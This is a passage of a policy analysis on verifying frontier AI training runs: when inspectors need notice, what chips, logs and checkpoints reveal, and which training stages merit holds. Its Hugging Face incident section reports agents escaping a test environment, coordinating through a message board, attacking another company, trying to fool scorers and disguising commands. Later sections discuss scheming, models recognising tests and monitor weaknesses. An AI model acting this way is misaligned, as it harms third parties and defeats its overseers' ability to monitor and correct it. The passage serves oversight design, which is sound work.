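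Announcing a visit lets the laboratory make sure that someone who understands its records is there to answer questions. Without that person, the inspector may waste the journey. Notice also gives inspectors time to request documents, bring the right specialists and hire their own interpreter. An independent interpreter matters because the FDA has often relied on the inspected factory to translate, and it can't tell whether the translation is complete.

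Advance notice can also save both sides work. One nuclear licence holder, in a letter that the NRC quotes, argued that announcing an inspection would let it have an escort ready without delay. This argument is somewhat reasonable where an unprepared visitor could get hurt, but an hour's wait for an escort can also warn the site. The NRC's rule gives inspectors the same access as regular plant employees once they have gone through the normal checks for identity, security and radiation safety.

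Hosts also use the notice period to protect secrets. When the IAEA asks to visit a location in the United States under the Additional Protocol, it gives the government at least 24 hours' notice, and the government notifies the site in writing. The site then identifies any export-controlled military technology and national security information, with help from an advance team if one is available, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. An AI developer would want time to do the same for its model weights and unpublished methods, since a leak could harm it far more than the interruption. But a host can use the same measures to hide evidence of violations. It is better for the two sides to agree before any visit on what inspectors may never see, so that the host has less to hide at short notice.

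Unannounced visits in another country can also cause diplomatic offence. FDAnews' *India Not Getting Advance Notice of Inspections, Officials Charge* reports that Indian officials accused FDA of leaving out Indian inspectors, who were supposed to attend as observers under a February 2014 agreement, and that FDA denied it. But each extra party that learns of a visit beforehand is another possible source of leaks, and in a treaty between rivals the host government may be the party under suspicion.

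### Announced stages and random visits

Inspectors can use announced visits to check known records and unannounced visits to investigate suspicions. FDA normally announces its routine inspections of clinical trials, which cover particular trials that a company has submitted in support of a drug. When it follows up a complaint, it normally arrives unannounced and may look at several trials, according to *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes*.

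The two methods can also strengthen each other. The IAEA explains that under the Additional Protocol, a state must give it an expanded declaration of its nuclear activities as well as broader access. Inspectors can compare the site with the declaration and recognize an undeclared machine as a possible violation. Stage notice could serve the same purpose for a training run if it included a description of the work, which inspectors could check both at the announced stage and on other days.

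Those other days have to be hard to predict. Von Stengel (2014) analyses a game in which an inspector must spread a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods. If the developer knows the number, it can count the visits and will be safe from inspection after the last one. A regime with a fixed number of visits should therefore hold one in reserve until the end or keep the total secret.

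Suppose inspectors make five unannounced visits on random days during the example run's 145 days of pre-training, and the developer does something forbidden for ten days in the middle. There is about a 30% chance that at least one visit falls within those ten days, which would be enough to deter the developer in the earlier example if the inspectors recognised the violation on sight. If the developer had a day's notice and could stop and hide the work overnight, the chance of detection would fall to almost nothing. If traces of the work lasted another 20 days and the developer could not remove them, the chance would rise to about 69%.

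## How does a training run differ from a physical operation?

Most of the reasons for sending inspectors to a building site or a nuclear test on a particular day are weaker for a training run, though a few are stronger. Some evidence from a training run lasts for years, such as the chips, which stay in their racks until somebody removes them, but an engineer can delete a log in a second with one command.

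### No decisive instant

A nuclear explosion releases nearly all its energy in about a millionth of a second. There is no yield to measure before the explosion, which destroys the device. Nobody can pause a test, store it and resume it later.

A training run spreads its work over months. The example run passes 10^26 operations at about step 126,000 of 630,000. That step adds about 8×10^20 operations, less than a thousandth of one per cent of the total so far. Lawmakers chose the 10^26 threshold, and the model is practically the same just before and just after that step. Caputo (2025) notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that models sometimes develop abilities that nobody predicted. But developers find out what a model can do by testing it, and they can repeat a test on the same checkpoint months later.

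Attending a training run is less useful to inspectors than attending a physical operation such as a nuclear test, which they cannot observe afterward. If the developer saves the state of the run at step 126,000, inspectors who arrive a month late can test the same model, and may also have the developer repeat part of the run from that point. This works only if the developer has kept the file and inspectors can tell it is the right one.

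Copying a model's weights out of the building is easy to miss and cannot be reversed, because inspectors can never be sure of finding every copy. At two bytes per weight, the example's 2 trillion weights fill about 4 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit connection can send in a little over five minutes. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI policy, argues that detecting a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Late checks therefore work better for rules about how developers train models than for rules meant to stop a model from existing.

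### What a visitor can see of a program

A chip looks the same whatever it is computing. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call computation "universal and fungible", meaning that any suitable hardware can do a given computation and an outsider can't tell which piece did it. A satellite photograph can show roughly how big a data centre is, but not what its machines are doing. Harack and colleagues write that a visitor inside, relying on human senses, could perceive the building's layout, the hardware and how it is connected, but would be very unlikely to pick up highly sensitive information. That should make hosts more willing to accept such visits, but the visitor would be just as unlikely to notice a forbidden program.

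Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes how missile inspectors used neutron readings to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. It contrasts this with software, which "leaves nothing to weigh or count". That is true of the program itself, but the article also acknowledges that the computing behind it leaves a measurable footprint.

The inspectors could go to the engineers instead, but the engineers may be anywhere, since they can start, stop and alter a run from a laptop. When Meta trained Llama 3, software handled nearly all the interruptions. On the day of an announced stage, there may be nobody in the data centre who knows much about the run. An inspector would need an account on the developer's systems more than a pass to the building, and could use it from another city.

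Even the engineers' screens can mislead inspectors, because the program that draws the loss curve reads it from a file and can just as easily draw last week's curve or one from another model. Visitors to a nuclear test avoided this problem by bringing their own cable. The nearest equivalent for a training run would be for inspectors to pick a checkpoint on the spot and watch the staff resume training from it. That would be much harder to fake than a graph, but it would only show what happened on the chips used in the demonstration.

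The developer can also fork the run. On day 29, it could copy the current checkpoint, continue the declared run in front of the inspectors, and train the copy on other chips with forbidden data. The declared run would continue unchanged, and every record of it would be genuine. A reactor or a carcass can't be copied this way. Harack and colleagues point out that a host can usually prove easily that it did something, but it is hard to prove that it did nothing else. Watching one branch therefore has limited value unless inspectors can also account for the chips that might be running another.

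### What remains physical

People can alter digital records quickly, which is a reason to have inspectors on site. An administrator can delete a log or overwrite a checkpoint in seconds, whereas emptying a hall of 100,000 chips would take far longer. Inspectors who are already there can copy the records before anybody changes them. But this favours surprise visits or a permanent presence over attendance at an announced stage, because the developer could alter the records the night before. A commitment, the short fingerprint that a developer hands over when it saves a file, would expose later changes without a visit, but it can't show that the file was accurate when it was saved.

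The case for visits is stronger for hardware. Suppose the developer in the example declares a run on 100,000 chips and inspectors count 120,000 in the building. If the other 20,000 work at the same speed, they can do 10^26 operations in the 145 days the declared run takes. Harack and colleagues reason that, because the number of chips is finite, the more of the chips' work a developer can fully account for, the less room it has for a hidden run. This reasoning depends on a reliable count of the chips inside a building, which nobody can get from a satellite.

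Cabling shows which chips can exchange data quickly enough to train a model together. It may become less informative if developers can spread a run over many sites with little loss of efficiency, as Harack and colleagues deliberately assume they will be able to. Heat and power draw show whether the chips are working hard, and may give some clue to the kind of work.

Inspectors can't check everything by hand. They can't see the circuits inside an advanced chip, so a modified one may look normal. Harack and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped about 3.76 million chips for data centres in 2023, and they consider it infeasible to inspect every chip frequently. They would have inspectors check all of a data centre's hardware once, then return after repairs, on suspicion or at random. These visits don't need to coincide with a stage of training.

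*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates physical inspection as possible today but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Whether monitoring can be continuous depends on how many inspectors a regime can pay for. American inspectors monitored Votkinsk continuously, but they only had to watch the exits and the perimeter.

Inspectors can also question people on site. If a log shows that engineers restarted the run 28 times in ten days, an inspector can ask one of them to explain the ninth restart, then ask a colleague the same question. Interviews can be held by video, but the company can then more easily choose who appears and coach them off camera. Harack and colleagues doubt that interviews are much use when the stakes are high, because the host can keep witnesses away from inspectors or employ only loyal staff. This objection is serious between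 rival states, but weaker for a company whose engineers can leave for a competitor and whose government can punish them for lying.

### Where a run begins and ends

A nuclear test has an obvious start and finish, but a developer can keep working on a model long after pre-training. The developer can train it further with reinforcement learning. It can also merge models, most simply by averaging the corresponding weights of two versions that came from the same checkpoint, and the result may keep some of the skills of each. Or it can train a successor on text the model wrote, which is a form of distillation.

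All of these can take little compute compared with the original training. The table gives invented figures for work the developer might do after the example run, which used about 5×10^26 operations.

| Later work | New operations | How the figure arises |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days of RL on 5,000 chips | about 5×10^24 | 5,000 chips at 4×10^14 operations a second |
| Averaging two versions of the model | about 4×10^12 | An addition and a division for each of 2 trillion weights |
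| Training a successor with 200 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens written by the model | about 5×10^24 | 4×10^24 to write the text and 1.2×10^24 to train on it |

None of these jobs alone reaches 10^25 operations, the lower of the two legal thresholds in the example, yet each resulting model benefits from a run fifty times that size. If a rule counted only new operations, a developer could announce the big run, admit inspectors, and do the sensitive part later in a job it did not have to announce. A rule that counted everything that had contributed to a model would require inspectors to know which earlier runs and models it came from, and the count would have no natural stopping point.

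In early 2025, companies were reportedly disappointed with the returns from larger pre-training runs and were turning to "reasoning" models, which do more computation before they answer. Caputo warned then that laws built around pre-training would not cover this new source of progress. He acknowledged disagreement about whether returns were falling, but his warning applies either way. Daley, who still thinks training compute is worth monitoring for now, notes that reasoning models can gain new abilities without a new training run. An inspector who attended only the largest run would miss those gains.

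### The comparison with uranium enrichment

Researchers often compare training with uranium enrichment because the same equipment can make a permitted product or a forbidden one. Centrifuges can enrich uranium to the few per cent that most power reactors need or continue to weapon grade, and a cluster of chips can train a harmless model or a prohibited one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that both processes depend on an input that is hard to produce and that governments may be able to regulate.

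The comparison works well for capacity. Nuclear experts use a state's enrichment capacity to estimate its "breakout time", the minimum time it would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. The example cluster needs 29 days to do 10^26 operations, so inspectors who came every two months could arrive long after the developer had passed that threshold. But physics fixes the work needed to enrich a kilogram of uranium to a given level, while better algorithms can reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given ability, so a breakout time for a dangerous model would have to be revised repeatedly.

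The comparison starts to fail with the product. An instrument can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, and the samples that inspectors took at Fordow contained telltale particles. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no obvious equivalent to those particles in AI, and no nuclear precedent for catching violations through limited access to source code, chips or models. A file of weights is a long list of numbers, and inspectors have to test the model to learn what it can do.

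Another difficulty is that copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing, whereas a plant's accounts should come up 25 kilograms short if somebody removes 25 kilograms of uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, notes that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

In one respect, chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export controls, watches a list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. But only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, as Harack and colleagues note. Nuclear practice is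 therefore a fairly good guide to tracking and counting chips, but a poor guide to finding out what they have computed.

### Between missile silos and biotechnology

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have a more general way of comparing technologies that states might want to limit, based on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. Integration is how widely the technology is used across a country's armed forces and economy. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look more closely, and when integration is high, a closer look exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

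Daley takes missile silos and biotechnology from their examples as the two extremes. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and are hard to mistake for anything else. In biotechnology, the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of legitimate trade secrets. Daley puts large computing clusters somewhere in between. They are conspicuous industrial installations that need a lot of power and cooling, but the same cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and the military. To confirm that a run stayed below a limit, monitors might ask how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work.

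By the same two measures, enrichment is hard to distinguish but not very integrated. A rival touring an enrichment plant learns little about the host's army or the rest of its industry, which helps explain why states have accepted intrusive nuclear inspections. They may be less willing to open an AI company's systems to inspectors.

Disagreement over access can prevent a treaty. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Seismometers couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections created opportunities for spying. The two sides had other disputes too, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

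Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about verifying limits on AI. Harack and colleagues reply that this view overlooks methods that could check a computation without revealing its contents. They may be right, but Daley considers it still a conjecture that monitoring can separate evidence of compliance from secrets when the other side is a hostile state. Until such methods are proven, a visit to the server hall will be relatively easy to negotiate but give little evidence about the run, while access to the code and data will be far more informative but much harder to obtain.

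### Are companies easier to audit than factories?

Some advocates of inspection think software is less invisible than people claim, because AI companies already record so much of what they do. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that companies constantly log experiments and computing jobs to track chip use and preserve their research. Inspectors could get read-only access to these logs, along with code and internal messages, and use AI systems to search them for violations. They would also work beside the staff, so they could ask questions and examine the hardware.

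Training runs tend to leave more detailed records than physical operations do. When the Upper Big Branch mine directed extra air towards inspectors, little trace remained of the airflow an hour earlier, and few factories keep a searchable record of nearly everything their workers did last month. A job on a shared cluster normally leaves an entry showing who started it, when, and on how many chips. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists logs, codebases, monitoring systems, incident records and staff interviews among the sources an auditor could use, and includes continuous auditing as an option.

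The argument works best for companies that break rules carelessly or without much planning. A determined developer can turn off its own logging system for one job or use chips that the system doesn't cover. Cryptography can expose changes to a log entry after the developer has registered it, but if the developer never makes an entry, there is nothing to check. AI Frontiers also claims that most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes, but offers no evidence.

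Logs are therefore more reliable when inspectors can compare them with the hardware. If the logs account for 100,000 chips and inspectors count 120,000, the developer has to explain the other 20,000. AI Frontiers proposes a similar comparison across a whole country, using chip makers' sales records, satellite images and electricity use to look for computing power that companies have not declared. These checks need people on site some of the time, but not on day 29, because inspectors can read that day's entry on day 40 if the logs are complete.

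## Which stages of a training run call for notice or a halt?

If inspectors can read a complete log weeks later, they need advance notice of a stage only when arriving afterwards would be too late or would show them less. A halt needs a stronger reason because the developer also loses time on its chips. The table compares eight stages that a rule could name.

| Stage | Predictable? | Easy to define? | Risk it marks |
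|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | Yes, weeks or months ahead | Mostly, though trial runs blur it | A forbidden model may soon exist |
| Crossing a compute threshold | Yes, if the developer keeps updating the date | Yes, once the rule says which operations count | Larger models tend to be more capable |
| Each doubling of compute | Yes | Yes, for raw operations | Abilities may have grown since the last test |
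| Move from pre-training to RL | Yes, roughly | Fairly, though one model may go through many RL runs | The model learns to act for rewards, sometimes by cheating |
| First access to tools or the internet | Only if the developer plans it | Yes, with a list of tools | The model can affect other systems |
| Jump in measured capability | No | Only with an agreed test and margin | A dangerous ability may have appeared |
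| First internal use | Yes | Fairly, though testing shades into work | The model handles the company's real code and data |
| Release | Yes | Yes | Outsiders may misuse the model or keep copies |

### What each stage marks

Only a halt at the start of a run can keep a forbidden model from existing at all. Inspectors would have no model to test yet, so they could examine only the plan, the chips and the safeguards. Companies can choose to delay a start. Anthropic postponed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

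A developer can easily announce that a run has crossed 10^26 operations, but the model doesn't change in any real way at that point. A compute threshold is more useful for deciding which runs a rule covers than for deciding when inspectors should come.

The move to RL changes more, because the model now learns whatever earns a high score, including ways of cheating that the developer overlooked (reward hacking). Many RL tasks also let the model run code, so this may be the first time it can affect another computer. A developer may do many small RL runs, so a rule would have to define which ones count. The model's abilities and access to tools are probably a better basis for deciding that than the compute a run uses.

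Developers can easily announce planned internet access, which is now easier to identify as a distinct event than it used to be. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its frontier models without live internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). However, developers can't give notice of accidental access they don't know about.

A jump in capability is the most direct sign of danger, but also the hardest to schedule around. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests testing a model when it overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks, and again when it gets new tools or further training. OpenAI has proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. It would base the thresholds on perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the training loss, so the Instella model's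 loss of 1.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 5.5, as if the model were choosing between five or six equally likely tokens.

Developers can measure perplexity with little compute at any point in a run. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values because they come from its internal code. Inspectors could supply their own text for the measurement, but they would have to keep it secret so that nobody trained on it.

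A model's first internal use can expose problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by the company's own staff revealed new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before letting some staff use the model again.

Release is easy to recognise, and it is the last chance to act on a model whose weights the developer publishes. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. But much can go wrong before release. In the same month, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models, all from training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet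 Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI cautioned that these cases don't show how common such behaviour is.

### From compute intervals to capability levels

Early company policies tied testing to increases in compute. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a forum post on OpenAI's 2023 draft policy, says the draft called for tests for dangerous capabilities at least every time "effective" training compute doubled. Effective compute counts algorithmic improvements as extra operations, so it depends partly on the developer's own estimate of those improvements. Anthropic's policy of the same year allowed a fourfold increase between tests.

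The example run reaches 10^25 operations on day 3. If a test were required each time compute doubled from there, tests would fall around days 6, 12, 23, 46 and 93. If one were required only each time compute quadrupled, the tests would fall around days 12 and 46, and the developer could then train for another 99 days without one. The gaps grow because each doubling takes as much compute as all the training before it.

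A dangerous ability might appear within a single interval. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. If another ability emerged over a threefold increase or less, testing at every fourfold increase could miss it, so the post favors OpenAI's shorter interval. Neither interval works well for RL. In the example, 30 days of RL on 5,000 chips would add about 1% to the compute already used, so it would almost certainly trigger no test under either rule, whatever the model learned.

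OpenAI's later rules depend on capability and on who can use the model. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires adequate safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" capability level, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI applied this rule in August 2026, when it determined that its upcoming model Astra might have reached that level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. The determination depended on the company's own tests, and nobody could have announced its date months ahead.

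Other companies also combine several kinds of trigger. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve published policies. Nine address how often the company will test, and eight set conditions for halting development. Companies typically test during training and both before and after deployment.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show they comply with the AI Act, largely lets them choose the stages. Its safety and security chapter asks signatories to set "trigger points" for lighter tests, such as automated ones, throughout a model's life. A company can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the compute a model uses to answer, or the model's tools and permissions. It must describe and justify its choice in its safety framework. According to the text METR quotes, the Code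 also requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not yet reached.

A trigger point requires the company to run a test but doesn't entitle an inspector to attend. The flexibility is sensible because companies train models differently, though it makes their tests harder to compare. Coverage is a bigger problem, because a research prototype may fall outside the risk processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which apply to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally.

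### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were acting as agents, working on their own by running commands and using software. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can break into a program through a given flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities and was relying on isolation to contain them.

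The first signs had come in training two months earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run on 8 May could not reach the files its task required and tried to break out through Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file, and other agents soon found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around that time.

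On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later, the server failed under the agents' activity. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents found a new way out the next day.

Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI found evidence linking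 its agents to it.

Most of the stages in the table would not have brought inspectors in at the right time. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so it would never have reached the release stage. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, so a compute threshold would not have singled it out. Its internet access was unplanned, so OpenAI could not have given advance notice of it.

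The developer could have announced the start of the RL runs. Inspectors could then have asked how well the agents were isolated, whether every task had a solution, and who could stop the run. They would probably not have seen any misbehaviour at that point, because it grew as training went on. OpenAI later reviewed the agents' written reasoning and found that forbidden probing of their surroundings had increased over one of the training runs. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but the more serious cases rose sharply. These findings come only from OpenAI, since METR's investigation excluded the earlier incidents in training.

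A rule could therefore add an unscheduled halt, requiring the developer to stop the run and tell the inspectors after a serious alert. OpenAI has adopted the first part of this internally. Its teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The company says its present monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It is judging its own system in hindsight, but the claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans. Inspectors would have no time to travel after such an alert, so only an embedded evaluator could watch the response.

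### Is the finished model too late to test?

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, makes a general case for inspecting models during training in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). The paper concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities. A finished model can escape detection if it chooses well when to misbehave and nobody can properly understand its reasoning. An earlier checkpoint may scheme more clumsily. Further training could then teach the model to hide its scheming, or remove the visible signs without removing the cause.

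An earlier comparison shows that checkpoints of one model can behave quite differently. With Anthropic's permission, Apollo Research tested an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 and the released version. The released model schemed half as often when the prompt gave it no goal, but not significantly less when the prompt pushed it strongly towards one. The comparison can't show whether Anthropic reduced the tendency or only made it less visible. Someone who tested only the released model would not have seen the change, and so would not have known to ask what caused it.

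The Hugging Face incident supports Apollo's conclusion better than the argument behind it. The agents did not hide their intentions in their reasoning, and tests of the trained model did expose what they would do, but the discovery harmed another company's servers. Late tests worked for GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI found the problems and withheld the model. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and it has an interest in the answer because it plans to carry out such assessments itself. Its claim that a test of the last checkpoint gives no warning during the run is still well supported.

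Apollo proposes having outside evaluators test intermediate checkpoints, inspect the training data, and review how the developer responded to problems. For example, engineers who see alarming reasoning might go back to an earlier checkpoint and add examples of reasoning that looks better. Doing this once may be justified, but doing it many times may train the model to look good. Inspectors would want a record of each of these decisions. They are critical stages of the run, but no timetable could list them in advance.

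Almost none of this work requires anyone to be present on a particular day. Apollo expects the assessments to run alongside training without delaying a release, and suggests practising on old runs. It also proposes finding two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently and examining only the training data used between them. This requires the developer to have kept both checkpoints, so a list of stages could be as useful for deciding which checkpoints to save as for deciding when to visit.

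### Models that recognise a test

More frequent testing is less useful if the model can tell when it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this evaluation awareness rose from about 2% to 20.6% during an experimental RL run. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) also gives 20.6% for experimental RL models, but its starting figure of 1–2% comes from Claude Sonnet 3.7. A rise within one run is better evidence that RL caused the change than a difference between two companies' models. The measure relies on what models write in their reasoning, so it would miss a model that recognised a test without mentioning it.

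Test results can still be roughly accurate when a model recognises 20.6% of tests. A model might misbehave in 1% of the tasks it does not recognise as tests, and never in those it does. If it recognised a fifth of the tests at random, inspectors would measure a misbehaviour rate of about 0.8%. If it recognised 95%, they would measure 0.05% and might wrongly conclude that the model was safe. The result could also be badly off at 20.6% if the model mostly recognised the tests for its worst behaviour. Awareness of being tested does seem to affect conduct, since Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed that awareness and decreased when they added it.

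Stage notice doesn't warn the model, since nobody sends the notice to the developer and the model needn't know about it. The danger is in using the same tests at every stage, because the developer can prepare for them and the model may come to recognise them. Inspectors can vary the tests and keep them secret until the day they are used. They can also study what the model did in training, when its rewards were real. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access for this reason, including to the model's internal workings.

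Records of a model's behavior may be unreliable too. METR found that agents in the July incident disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. The two findings may refer to different records, but inspectors who rely on logs now have to consider tampering by the model as well as by the developer.

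### A safety case before RL begins

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a hold point for RL runs. A company would have to write a safety case before starting a frontier RL run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review it, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews.

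*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to decisions about developing a system, including training, as well as to deployment, while *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats them as arguments about deployment. A safety case made before a training run is about a model that doesn't exist yet, so the evidence has to come from earlier models, smaller runs and tests of the containment. OpenAI gathered this kind of evidence in August, when it kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it studied smaller ones.

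The start of a large RL run is the best of the eight stages for a hold. The developer chooses the date, the model may be about to gain new behaviors and capabilities, and a hold would not interrupt work already running on the chips. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his commentary *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that OpenAI's proposal would be enough but considers it a great improvement if the company carries it out in full.

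Under the proposal, only the company's managers would release the hold, much as a licence holder's own representative does in nuclear construction. Separate vetoes help because they prevent one impatient manager from starting the run alone. But all the reviewers work for a company that wants the model, and some may be judged on how quickly it is ready.

Outsiders also have reason to check the claims in a safety case. OpenAI's proposal includes an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. On 20 September, its monitors had detected an agent getting round the internet restrictions during training, but the automatic stop failed and engineers halted the run by hand, according to Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, which cites Fortune. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, as reported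 in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

A regulator could decide whether the run may proceed, as the NRC does for a new reactor, but it would need staff who can judge an RL run and decide quickly. A more modest rule would make the same stage a hold point for the company and a witness point for inspectors. Inspectors would receive the safety case before the managers voted, and could attend the review and record objections, but could not block the run. If something then went wrong, any recorded objections would show that the managers had been warned. OpenAI's later proposal for capability thresholds leaves open how anyone would enforce them and what governments would do.

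### The objection that any line is arbitrary

Many abilities grow gradually, so a fixed stage for a check is partly arbitrary. A check at 10^26 operations is inherently no better than one at 0.9×10^26, and a developer can stop just short of any threshold set by a rule.

A fixed stage for checks can be useful even if it doesn't mark a change in the model, as long as the parties agree on it beforehand. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests didn't mark a change in physics either, but both governments knew what it required. Without a fixed stage, a developer can always argue that this is the wrong week for a check, especially when a competitor is close behind. The exact date matters less when change is gradual. If forbidden probing rises steadily over several weeks, inspectors will learn about as much one day as the next. An ability that appears suddenly is more likely to develop unseen between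 two checks, which is a reason to add tests for the capabilities that matter most.

The objection is weak for stages that begin with a decision. Someone gives a model internet access, puts it to work on the company's code or publishes its weights on a particular date, and what the model can reach changes at once, however gradually it acquired its abilities. Inspectors can reduce a developer's incentive to stop just short of a compute threshold by setting the trigger well below the legal limit, as the nuclear testing protocol did, and by testing a few saved checkpoints that the developer did not know they would choose.

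## How can checkpoints show that a declared run took place as declared?

Testing a saved checkpoint shows what that model can do, but not whether it came from the run the developer declared, with the declared data, settings and amount of compute. Researchers have proposed checking this by sampling. The developer registers a fingerprint of each checkpoint during training, and inspectors later repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the run to see whether each checkpoint leads to the next. The mathematics is simple and the burden looks manageable, but the experiments so far have used models with thousands to millions of times fewer weights than the example run would train.

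### What a checkpoint must contain

A copy of the weights is enough to test a model but not to repeat part of its training. Developers usually train with an optimiser such as Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight and uses them to calculate the weight's next change. Restarting without those averages produces different weights. The table lists what a usable checkpoint has to hold, with sizes for the example run.

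| Content | Why a repeat needs it | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | They are the starting point | 12 terabytes |
| Optimiser state | It affects how far each weight moves next | 16 terabytes |
| Position in the data | It determines which text comes next | Negligible |
| Random seeds | They fix every choice the software makes by chance | Negligible |
| Code version and settings | They define the training step itself | Negligible |

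These sizes assume a common arrangement of 14 bytes per weight: 2 for the copy that the chips calculate with, 4 for a more precise master copy, and 4 for each of two running averages. A checkpoint of 2 trillion weights is then 28 terabytes. Over 145 days, daily checkpoints would fill about 4 petabytes (4,000 terabytes) and hourly ones about 97 petabytes. Saving every five minutes, as the software on the Fire-Flyer cluster does, would fill more than an exabyte (1,000 petabytes) if the developer kept everything. The developer would have to overwrite most of these copies, so inspectors need to agree with it beforehand on which ones it will keep.

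Berghoff (2020), working at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, drew up a similar list in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*. His list also includes a fingerprint of each item of training data and the order in which the run used the items. Without these, a developer could claim afterwards that it had trained on different text.

A run on 100,000 chips needs a more detailed training transcript. At the failure rate that Salpekar and colleagues reported, about three chips fail every hour. If training continues on the remaining chips, the transcript has to record which chips contributed to each step. Otherwise, rerunning an hour of training won't reproduce the original result, even if the developer reported it honestly. The transcript also has to record every restart at which engineers changed the code or the data mixture.

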